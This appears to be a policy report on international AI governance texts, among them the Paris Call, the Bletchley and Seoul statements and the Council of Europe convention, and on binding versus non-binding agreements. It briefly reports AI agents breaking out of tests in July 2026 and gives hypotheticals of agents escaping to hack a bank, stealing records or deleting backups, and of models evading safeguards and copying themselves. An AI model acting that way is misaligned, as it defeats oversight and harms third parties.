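The Paris Call does not quite fit any of these routes. Macron brought together a chosen group, whose members had to accept the wording, and other governments and companies could join afterwards. French officials presumably wrote the draft, since Macron convened the meeting. One phrase also suggests a French drafter. The signatories refer to legal responsibility "in case of large-scale damages", evidently meaning harm, but in English law "damages" usually means money awarded by a court. French speakers use the plural *dommages* for harm. This is weak evidence, because many people who draft diplomatic texts in English are not native speakers.

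Other passages look like the work of several people. Near the beginning, the signatories state that everyone has a role in protecting societies while enabling research, innovation and wider use of AI, and they repeat this at greater length in the next sentence. One sentence may have been a proposed replacement for the other, and the penholder kept both. Developers also qualify their promise on outside evaluation twice in one sentence, with "where appropriate" and "as appropriate". Two participants could have asked for the same protection, or one drafter could have added both out of caution.

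The signatories also write that "today's discussions" had shown three areas of consensus. But they published a detailed text the same day, and companies as well as governments had to approve it, so the passage about consensus was probably written before the discussions took place. This is normal at summits, but it makes such a passage poor evidence of what people said in the discussions.

Canada and the Netherlands then published versions that do not match.

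| | Prime Minister of Canada | Government of the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security |
| Posted | 9 November, 13:40; changed at 19:28 | 10 November, 10:48 UTC |
| Areas where results are urgent | "transparency, incident reporting and risk management" | "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" |
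| Governments | 6: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands | 9: the same six, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | 10, including Sakana AI | 9, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society organisations | 4 | None |
| Later signatures | "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated" | Not mentioned |

In the opening paragraphs and the first commitment, the Canadian and Dutch texts differ only in the list of areas where results are urgent. The Dutch and Élysée versions include "verification" in that list, and the Canadian version doesn't. Careless copying is unlikely to explain the difference, because the "and" has also moved so that the Canadian list reads properly without the word. Somebody seems to have edited the list deliberately, either to add "verification" or to remove it.

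The times on the pages do not show which happened. If the Canadian page gives Ottawa time, it went up 55 minutes before the French page, which the Élysée dates to 20:35 in Paris, so Canadian staff might have posted an earlier draft. But they changed their page almost six hours later, and the change could have affected the wording, the list of signatories or only the layout. The posting times also do not show when the negotiators agreed on a phrase. Establishing the order would require the drafts or an official's account.

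Verification means checking a claim instead of trusting whoever makes it. In arms control it can involve inspectors and access to secret sites, so a government or company might hesitate over the word. The word has little practical effect here, because it appears nowhere else in the Dutch text and no promise depends on it. But both versions list Canada as a signatory, so a campaigner who wants inspections of AI laboratories can quote the Dutch copy to show that Canada called for urgent results on verification, and a Canadian official can reply that the word is missing from the version on the prime minister's website.

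The lists of signatories were less settled than the wording. Libnanews, relying on the Élysée's announcement, counted seven participating companies, fewer than on either the Canadian or the Dutch list. Some companies may still have been clearing the text with their lawyers when France made its announcement, but there is no public explanation for Sakana AI's absence from the Dutch list. The Canadian and Dutch lists probably come from the same original. They open with the same sentence, and both put Norway before the Netherlands, which is not alphabetical order in English. The opening sentence mentions only heads of state, heads of government and chief executives, but the Canadian list also includes four civil society organisations. The organisers may have added them late, or the Dutch may have removed them because they did not fit the description.

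Canada's note that the statement "is being updated" is also unclear. It probably refers to the names, but it could also mean the text. A government that joined in December would want to know which, and would also need to ask Paris whether it was agreeing to verification.

### How "issues of control" became "loss of control"

Drafters save time by reusing agreed language, which is wording that governments have accepted before. An official who objects to it has to explain what has changed. Reuse can begin within hours. UN Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch and repeated its request for an institution almost word for word, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) shows. UN staff may have seen the text in advance. By repeating it, Guterres could support the leaders without going beyond what they had all accepted, and later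 drafters can now cite him too.

Governments have been less consistent about loss of control. They have returned to the idea several times since 2023, usually with new wording.

| Date | Text | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Models that evade safeguards, deceive people, or copy and adapt themselves without explicit human approval |
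| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | None |
| September 2026 | Call for Control | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control" |

The Bletchley wording is so mild that a reader could miss the danger. An "issue of control" might be a chatbot that ignores an instruction about its tone. Yet the governments listed it with intentional misuse as one of two sources of substantial risk, and people who worried about AI were fairly pleased. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant gave the wording "maybe B+". The participant noted that it did not allude to AI taking over, but thought the number and importance of the countries that signed was very good. The mild wording may have helped persuade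 those countries to sign, although no published draft shows a stronger version.

At Seoul, ministers listed things a model might do that testers could look for. An institute can test whether a model tries to copy itself, but it would struggle to test for "issues of control". The ministers' list did not become standard wording. Governments left the subject out at New Delhi, and the leaders who revived it in September 2026 did not reuse the list.

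The Call turns the danger of losing control of AI into the principle that people should be in charge. A government that thinks loss of control is far-fetched can still agree with that principle, so it is easy to sign. It is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify which people. A model that does exactly what its developer wants is under human direction, even if the government of the country where it operates has no say. Støre and Stubb had good reason to leave that open if they wanted signatures from governments with very different views about companies and the state. On the same day, the UN's scientific panel on AI released a brief on AI safety and "risks from loss of human control", according to WAM, so the plainer term was already in use around the launch.

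The Paris signatories adopted that plainer term. They mention the Call as groundwork but do not repeat its sentence on human direction. Their passage is closer to the Bletchley one, since both put misuse first and control second, and connect control with alignment. The later drafters may have worked from the earlier text, but the resemblance does not prove it, because AI researchers have long divided the risks in much the same way.

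They also made two substantive changes. They replaced "issues" with "loss", which leaves less room to treat the problem as a minor fault, and they added "growing autonomy" as a possible cause, separate from misalignment. An agent might share its user's goal and still do damage because it had too much freedom, for example by deleting a company's backups to make room for the files it was asked to store. Under the Bletchley wording, a government could have argued that this was just a badly designed product. The incidents of July 2026 and the presence of companies whose researchers use these terms every day probably made the stronger wording easier to accept, and neither China nor the United States had to approve it.

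Later in the text, the Paris signatories refer to "AI control incidents", a term that they do not define.

British officials face a related choice as they prepare the Manchester Compact for the G20, because Burnham wants human control to be one of its guardrails. The Paris wording is clearer, but the United States and China have not signed it. Both countries accepted the Bletchley wording in 2023, so a penholder who wants agreed language on control would probably have to start from that text.

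## Why do some governments decline to sign?

Governments that decline to sign a joint statement on AI risk seldom explain why. Britain did give a specific reason for refusing the Paris summit statement of February 2025. The American government has mostly expressed a general dislike of regulation. China has objected to exclusive groups of countries, but does not seem to have explained why it joined neither of the two calls of autumn 2026. The documents these governments signed instead are often better evidence of their reasons than their public comments.

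### The Paris summit statement of February 2025

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) says that people from more than 100 countries took part. Fewer countries signed it; The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58, including China, France and India. The European Union and the African Union Commission also signed.

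The signatories of the AI Action Summit statement wrote little about danger. In their paragraph on trust and safety, they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and say they will keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. The paragraph does not mention weapons, cyber attacks or the thresholds for severe risk that ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose by then. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, described a shift from an exclusive focus on safety to the adoption of AI, which was already clear from the summit's name.

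Britain abstained because the statement did not go far enough on the technology's effects on national security, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025). The United States does not seem to have given a formal reason. Vice President JD Vance warned in his summit speech that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and most people took that as the explanation. The Americans may also have objected to the signatories' aim of avoiding "market concentration", reported in Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, because the biggest AI companies are American. They may have disliked the word "sustainable" in the title too, since the same administration later objected to environmental language in the G7.

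The United States probably declined to sign in Paris more because its government had changed than because of any single phrase in the statement. It had signed at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, and the Paris summit took place three weeks after President Trump took office.

ThePrint interpreted the two refusals as a sign of a growing divide over how to govern AI. But MeriTalk reported that both countries signed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The American signature is consistent with Vance's objection, because the New Delhi text is voluntary throughout and puts innovation first. The British signature is harder to explain, because Britain had objected that the Paris text was too weak on national security, and the New Delhi text recognises the importance of security only in general terms. Britain may have changed its mind, or it may have refused in Paris partly to stay close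 to Washington.

### Who stayed out in autumn 2026

Many large countries had not signed the Call for Control when it launched, including the United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called France's absence particularly visible, because Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Ireland had signed. Two days after the launch, the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented. The article also warned against confusing a missing signature with opposition.

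That was good advice in France's case. Seven weeks later Macron launched the Paris Call, which builds on the Call for Control. He may have preferred to lead his own initiative, although no French official seems to have said so. Britain and Japan, which were also missing in September, are on the Dutch list for the Paris Call. The British government has not publicly explained its absence either. Darren Jones, the former minister who wanted Britain to sign, pointed to the country's dependence on American models, but he was describing the government's likely motives from outside it.

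The American absence from the Paris Call was more deliberate, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. The US government seems to have given no reason for not signing. The closest is a general remark by Trump, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The Paris signatories promised no new regulation, but they listed "a clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" among the things everyone agreed on, which an administration with Trump's views would find difficult to sign. The administration had less reason to avoid the meeting, since Trump has also called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that need watching.

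China did not sign the Paris Call either, and it is unclear whether it had the chance. The Élysée's participant list, as ABC Color reported it, includes representatives of the United Nations and the OECD but no Chinese official. Google and Meta also did not sign, as Stanciuc noted, and neither seems to have said why.

### Washington's deals with companies

The American government has preferred to deal with its companies directly. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let Commerce Department officials examine their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The officials look for cyber security, misuse and other national security risks, much as the British institute does. In August the White House met the leading companies to clear up confusion over how it would regulate frontier models.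 Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the White House had not published the rules.

On 29 September, eight days after the launch of the Call for Control, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

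The accord's promise of outside checks may be no weaker than that of the Paris Call, in which developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". But the two promises may differ, because an auditor can check that a company follows its own procedures without testing a model. The accord also shows that Google and Meta are willing to make voluntary safety promises. They may object to something in the Paris text, or see little benefit in making promises to governments other than their own.

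The weakness of this approach for other countries is that they have no part in it. If a company that signed the accord dismissed its auditor, the White House could complain that the company had broken its word, but a minister in Nairobi or Copenhagen would know only what the newspapers reported and would have no promise to invoke.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States still signs declarations with other governments when it has chosen the subject. It does this mainly through Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 to make AI supply chains more secure. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed a Pax Silica declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That is more countries than signed the Call for Control at its launch.

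On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The full text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines two things the signatories want to protect. Sensitive technology includes materials, software and knowledge that would give hostile actors a meaningful military advantage or "undue economic leverage". A chip design could fall under this definition. Critical infrastructure includes assets such as the ports, power supplies and data networks that AI supply chains depend on.

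The signatories call protecting these things "a shared endeavor" and say they are "resolved to establish working groups". The five groups proposed in the American announcement would cover policies that favour innovation, the adoption of AI in key industries, supply chains, supply chain security hubs, and security and resilience. The last group might discuss model safety, but the signatories do not say so, and they do not commit to any export control, inspection or date.

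Even this small group could not agree on what to call the technology. Trump signed an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*, and the Americans used the new term throughout the declaration. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. No such system exists yet, and a British or Indian official would probably not want to sign a text about protecting its supply chains. The signatories settled this with a footnote: "For some participants, 'super intelligence' refers to 'artificial intelligence.'" The footnote does not name the participants, so each government can use whichever term it likes at home.

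Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign a week later, but there appears to be no public confirmation that they did. All except Sweden had signed the Call for Control, so those three evidently see no conflict between the two texts.

### The American dialogue with China

The United States has also dealt with China directly. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and that both leaders had accepted the new American term (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

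By mid-November the incident channel was still not working. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Relying on such contact could be dangerous in an emergency. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would need to learn quickly that it was an accident, but the one American they knew how to reach might be asleep or on a plane.

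Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second requires much less human involvement. If a general orders an attack and a drone then picks its own targets, a human has launched the operation but has not made every decision in it.

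Neither government included the agreement in a written statement after the talks, so nobody can settle the point by reading it. The Chinese account was different again. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That sounds close to the main principle of the Call for Control, which neither leader signed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the leaders' understanding, but said that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

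Leaders can reach an oral understanding without weeks of bargaining over wording, and they do not have to defend a text at home. But officials who were not in the room cannot tell what they are supposed to carry out, and either side can later deny that it agreed to anything.

### China's objection to exclusive groups

The Chinese government's main public complaint is about groups that leave it out. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration the day after the signing, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity, VOA reported. She said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive groupings. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". It argued that excluding China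 would raise costs, slow innovation and cause the signatories' own companies to lose customers.

The United States replies that Pax Silica reduces dependence on suppliers who could use that dependence as leverage, and that it is not meant to isolate any one country. This account of how the policy works is not very convincing, because on 16 November, the day after the signing, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations can rent in data centres abroad.

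China's signing record mostly fits its complaint. It signed at Bletchley, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi, all large summits that it attended.

| Text | United States | United Kingdom | China | Reason given for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | – |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | None known |
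| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | UK: too weak on national security; US: no formal reason |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | – |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | None known |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | On the Dutch list only | Did not sign | None known |
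| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | China: opposes exclusive groupings |

The complaint does not explain China's absence from the Call for Control, because any government could endorse that text and its main proposal was an institution for members of the United Nations to explore. Chinese leaders may have disliked the sections on independent evaluation and verification, or seen no reason to join a text that the United States had ignored. These are guesses, because the Chinese government does not seem to have explained its decision.

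### The cost of a missing signature

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so if neither government signs a statement, its signatories cannot rely on the regulators with the most power over those developers. A Dutch or Norwegian regulator may be able to stop a company from selling an unsafe product in its own country, but it cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco where the company is training its next model. This is a serious gap because the incidents of July 2026 happened during testing, before any customer was involved.

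Companies can partly make up for their government's absence by signing themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed the Paris Call although the US government did not. But a government can still overrule a company that has signed, as the American block on early access for Britain's AI Security Institute showed. Neither published list for the Paris Call includes a Chinese company, so the text has no signatory at all from China, which has the second-largest AI industry.

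Still, the effect of a missing signature is easy to exaggerate. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul, but testing before release was still voluntary there in September 2026. When a government was not going to regulate anyway, its absence makes little difference to regulation. It probably does more to limit access to information, since only the American and Chinese governments can order their own developers to share what they know.

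### Do smaller groups agree on stronger wording?

Some people think it helps when reluctant governments stay out, because the rest can agree on stronger wording. The Paris Call is the best evidence for this. Its signatories named loss of control as a risk, and its developers committed to building ways to shut models down. The much larger group that supported the New Delhi declaration agreed on nothing comparable.

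The other texts fit the argument less well. The United States and Britain did not sign the 2025 Paris summit statement, yet its one paragraph on trust and safety is mild. The leaders behind the Call for Control did not have to satisfy the American or Chinese government either, and they made requests instead of promises. The San Francisco Declaration may be the hardest case. Its ten signatories are close partners with a common interest, China was not there to object, and the American government had called the meeting, yet they produced only definitions and a plan for working groups. By contrast, the United States and China both accepted the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm.

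Leaving out reluctant governments therefore seems to help only when the others already want to promise something. The Paris Call's firmest promise, on shutdown, came from companies, which can build a shutdown mechanism without asking a foreign government. They made the promise four months after AI agents had broken out of a test, when refusing would have looked bad. France might have obtained it even with the United States among the signatories, since it required nothing of the US government. American negotiators would probably have objected more to the sentence on a regulatory framework.

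## How does a joint statement differ from a binding agreement?

A government that breaks a treaty breaks international law, and the other parties can demand that it comply or make up for the damage. If it ignores a joint statement, the other governments can only complain. The difference depends on whether the governments intended to take on legal obligations, which can't be determined from the document's title or the importance of its subject alone. Their intent is sometimes so unclear that governments have gone to court over it.

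Legal force is also a poor guide to how much a text demands. The first treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. The Paris Call is not binding, but in it, developers promised to be able to shut models down during training, a stage the treaty mostly does not cover.

### The legal test

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets the rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties. Under its Article 2, a treaty is a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". Governments can therefore call a treaty a pact, a protocol or an exchange of notes. The reference to international law excludes political promises and ordinary contracts, such as a lease on an embassy. France and the United States never joined the Convention,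 but the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, treats this definition as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined.

To judge whether governments meant a text to be binding, lawyers look first at its verbs. In English, drafters of treaties normally write that the parties "shall" do something, and drafters of non-binding texts write that the participants "will" do it. "Will" is one of the strongest verbs in the AI declarations, but to a treaty lawyer it suggests a political promise. British officials also avoid "agree", "parties" and "enter into force" in texts they do not want to be binding. Other governments use the same words differently, so the verb alone is weak evidence of what they intended.

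The final clauses of a text are usually better evidence of whether it is binding. They cover matters such as entry into force, amendment, disputes and withdrawal, which governments would hardly need to address if they had made no legal commitment. Many treaties also require ratification, in which a state formally accepts the obligations after signing, often with its parliament's approval. But some treaties bind states as soon as they sign, so a text without a ratification clause may still be a treaty.

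Registration with the United Nations is another sign that a text is meant to be binding. Under Article 102 of the UN Charter, members must register their treaties, and they cannot rely on an unregistered one before a UN body, including the ICJ. Governments sometimes use this rule to show that they do not want to be bound. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and human rights in Europe, 35 states wrote that the text was "not eligible for registration".

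By these signs, the Paris Call is very unlikely to be a treaty. Its signatories "commit" and "agree" to many things, but it sets no date for entry into force and does not provide for ratification. Companies, which cannot become parties to a treaty, also signed it. The Call for Control is an even clearer case because it consists mostly of the leaders' requests to others.

### Two disputes at the International Court of Justice

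In the 1970s Greece and Turkey disagreed about rights to the seabed under the Aegean. Their prime ministers met in Brussels in May 1975 and issued a joint communiqué saying that the International Court of Justice should resolve the question. Greece brought the case by itself the following year, arguing that Turkey had already accepted the court's authority.

In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), the judges said they knew of no rule that prevents a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement. Nobody had signed or initialled the communiqué between Greece and Turkey, but the judges based their decision on its terms and the circumstances in which the leaders had issued it. Turkey had been willing to consider submitting the dispute to the court jointly, but had not accepted that Greece could do so alone. The judges concluded that the communiqué gave them no authority to hear the case.

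In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), a dispute over islands and a sea boundary, Bahrain argued unsuccessfully that the signed minutes of a meeting were not a binding agreement. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had signed the minutes in Doha in December 1990. The minutes recorded that Saudi Arabia would continue to mediate until May 1991, after which the parties could take the matter to the ICJ. Qatar did so that July. Bahrain's foreign minister said that he had never meant to sign a binding agreement and that his country's constitution would not have allowed him to make one about territory in this way.

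The judges held that the minutes were binding because they recorded commitments the ministers' governments had accepted, as well as a discussion. Bahrain's minister, having signed such a text, could not later say he had intended only a political understanding. Qatar had waited six months to register the minutes with the UN, but the judges did not think the delay made them less binding.

A minister who signs a detailed summary of talks on AI could bind their government to its terms. If the summary states that each government accepts a duty to report serious incidents within three days and that either may take a dispute to arbitration, the minister could struggle to escape those duties by calling the document a summary. A statement with neither specific duties nor a means of settling disputes carries much less risk.

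An exchange of diplomatic notes can change what one government owes another. Britain and Rwanda began their cancelled asylum scheme with a memorandum of understanding in April 2022 and replaced it with a treaty in 2023. After Britain dropped the scheme, the two governments exchanged notes on 13 and 14 November 2024 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Rwanda v UK Award*, 2026). By a majority, the three arbitrators found that Rwanda had agreed in diplomatic notes to give up further payments, according to Arab News' *Britain will not have to pay Rwanda millions over asylum deal* (2026). Aceris Law's *Rwanda v. UK* (2026) highlights the legal consequences of writing "acceptable" in a note. The case concerned changes to an existing treaty, so it does not show that an ordinary joint statement can create a debt.

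### The International Law Commission's work

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has been trying since 2023 to clarify how non-binding agreements differ from treaties. In June 2026 the chair of its drafting committee presented five draft conclusions. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) explains that the participants' intention decides whether an agreement is binding. If they do not state it expressly, lawyers should consider all the other evidence together, including how the participants behaved afterwards. A label such as "memorandum of understanding" does not settle the matter. Fife cites *Somalia v. Kenya*, in which the International Court of Justice decided in 2017 that a document with that title was a treaty.

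The Commission's members disagreed about how far to trust a disclaimer, a clause in which the participants say that their text is not binding. Forteau, the expert leading the work, had proposed in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2025) that an express statement by all the parties be treated as sufficient evidence of their intention. The Commission changed this to "normally sufficient". A disclaimer might conflict with another clause in the same text, such as one sending disputes to a court. Some members still wanted lawyers to presume that a text with a disclaimer was not binding, while others feared that this would let governments write binding duties and then deny them.

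According to *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026), the members also stressed that a text does not become binding merely because it lacks a disclaimer. This matters for short leaders' declarations, which may leave out legal clauses.

Governments may be able to put a binding duty in a text that is otherwise political. Santalova describes two regional codes on piracy and crime at sea that are expressly non-binding except for one provision each, on mutual assistance in one and on consultations in the other. Drafters of an AI declaration could try the same approach, making only the duty to report an incident binding. Forteau argued that a single binding provision makes the whole agreement a treaty, but has promised to address the exceptions. In either case, the governments would probably need the approval that their own laws require for a treaty,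 so the process would be slower than for a joint statement.

The Commission's definition fits some AI statements better than others. It includes agreements between government agencies, but Forteau is interested in texts that contain commitments, and the Five Eyes agencies made none in June 2026. The drafting committee deliberately left out private bodies, so the companies' promises in the Paris Call fall outside its work. The definition also covers only written agreements, so it would not include the oral understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November, although Fife noted that oral agreements can also be binding.

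Open calls raise another difficulty, because a government that joins later may understand the text differently from the original signatories. The committee discussed this problem but has not resolved it. Forteau is due to propose a list of the signs of intention in 2027, along with conclusions on the legal effects of non-binding texts. Some governments are wary of this work because they chose informal agreements for their flexibility and do not want new rules for them.

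### A disclaimer in practice

The statement that British and Norwegian ministers signed on 12 November 2026 looks fairly formal. In the version the Cabinet Office published, each minister signs "for the Government of" his country, and the text says they signed two copies in Oslo. The date in that line is still in square brackets, apparently left over from a draft.

But the final paragraph states that the statement "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". The ministers call their governments "Participants" rather than parties, and cooperation depends on each government's laws, policies and available resources. Nothing else in the text conflicts with the disclaimer, so it would almost certainly be enough to show that the statement is not binding under the Commission's draft.

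The ministers had not promised much anyway. They "committed to explore" working together in six areas, including computing infrastructure, defence, and exchanges between Britain's AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart. They could keep that promise by holding talks that lead to nothing. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), from eight months earlier, uses the same wording, so the Norwegians probably reused it. Without the disclaimer, a government that held no talks at all might have faced an awkward legal argument, but as it stands the other side would have only a political complaint.

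### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is also open to countries outside Europe. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 countries and the EU as signatories, including Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway and the United States. Only the EU had ratified it, at a ministerial meeting in Moldova on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). In a leaflet, the Council of Europe counts all G7 members as signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are not on the database's list in their own names, so it presumably counts them through the EU.

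The Convention is not yet in force because five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, and at least three months must then pass. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member of the Council, so at least four more ratifications are needed, including three from member states. If those four had come on 15 December 2026, the treaty would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

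A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it does not have to carry out the treaty's duties. Under the Vienna Convention, it should still not defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not join. The United States signed a treaty about AI under President Biden in 2024 but has no obligation to apply it.

| | Paris Call | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Develop a common framework for evaluation; developers disclose known risks and build means of shutting models down | Adopt or maintain measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law; assess and reduce risks; provide remedies |
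| Who takes them on | Governments and companies | States and the EU |
| Scope | Frontier models | AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Exemptions | No general ones, but many promises apply only "where appropriate" or within a developer's control | National defence; parties need not cover national security, or most research before a system is available for use |
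| Entry into force | None; signatories made a political commitment at once | After five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members |
| Monitoring | Nobody named | Reports to a conference of the parties, the first within two years of joining; national oversight bodies |
| Disputes | No procedure | Negotiation or another peaceful means that the parties choose |
| Withdrawal | No procedure | Written notice, which takes effect after at least three months |

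States that join the Convention must act, but they can largely choose how. They may use laws, administrative measures or "other measures", and adjust them to the severity and likelihood of harm. They must apply the Convention's rules to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, they can apply the same rules or take other suitable measures.

Three signatories had already stated different plans for private companies in the Dutch Treaty Database. Norway said it would apply the Convention's principles and obligations to them, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". A bank that uses AI to judge loan applications could therefore face the Convention's rules in Norway and perhaps only voluntary guidance in Ukraine, and both governments could still be complying with the treaty. This flexibility helps countries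 with different legal systems join, but it makes it harder to show that any of them has broken the treaty.

The exemptions are especially important for frontier AI. States do not have to apply the Convention to research on a system before it is available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that escaped from a test and stole medical records would probably meet that condition. If the agent broke into a software company without exposing anyone's personal data, a government might argue that the condition was not met. The shutdown promise in the Paris Call does not depend on whether this condition is met.

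Unlike the Paris Call, the Convention will, once in force, require governments that have joined to report to one another and provide ways for people to complain when AI has seriously affected their rights. But no international court will automatically hear disputes, and the conference of the parties cannot fine a government that does too little.

### What a non-binding text can do in law

A non-binding text can still affect what a binding one means, because lawyers interpret a treaty partly by what its parties later agree and do about it. Fife reported that some members of the Commission had pointed out that an agreement need not be binding to count as evidence of this practice. For instance, the Framework Convention requires its parties to assess risks but does not list the tests they must run. If the parties later jointly declared that a proper assessment should include tests of cyber capability,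 a court could use that declaration to interpret the duty. The Paris Call would carry much less weight, since only some of the Convention's signatories support it and they did not write it to explain the Convention.

Non-binding wording can also become law when a legislature adopts it. In 2023, OECD member governments revised the definition of an AI system in their non-binding principles. EU legislators then used a very similar definition in the AI Act, as did the Council of Europe in its convention on AI. A company outside the EU's reach can ignore the OECD's version, but one that sells AI in Europe may be fined under the Act if it misjudges whether the Act covers its product.

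Some countries also have rules on disclosing non-binding texts. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the US government to tell Congress about international agreements that the president makes without the Senate. An amendment passed in December 2022 also requires the State Department to send Congress non-binding instruments that could significantly affect American foreign policy, or that senior members of the relevant committees ask about in writing. The amendment does not cover instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so it may not cover the NSA's part in joint cyber guidance.

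The United States signed neither of the two calls of autumn 2026, so it has no text to report to Congress. The San Francisco Declaration could qualify for reporting because it concerns relations with nine partners and the supply of advanced technology. Congress would then receive the text but would not get a vote on whether the president should have signed it.

Santalova wrote that members of the Commission were more cautious about other possible effects, including estoppel, a rule that can stop a state from going back on a position that another state has relied on. If a government could face legal claims whenever others relied on its political statements, it might stop making them or fill them with even more qualifications.

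Companies face a different legal risk, because consumer protection laws in many countries forbid misleading claims. A developer that advertised a shutdown mechanism it had not built could face legal action at home. The case would rest on what the company told its customers, not on treaty law. A promise as vague as supporting evaluation "where appropriate" would be hard to prove false.

### Why governments choose the weaker form

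*Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (Lipson, 1991) gives four reasons why governments avoid treaties. They may need an agreement quickly, want to avoid ratification, expect to revise the terms, or prefer not to make a formal and visible pledge. The first three apply well to AI. The fourth fits less well, because supporters of the Paris Call and the Call for Control avoided legal obligations but made their political ones public. Macron announced the Paris Call to the world's press, and signatories of the Call for Control wanted people to notice it.

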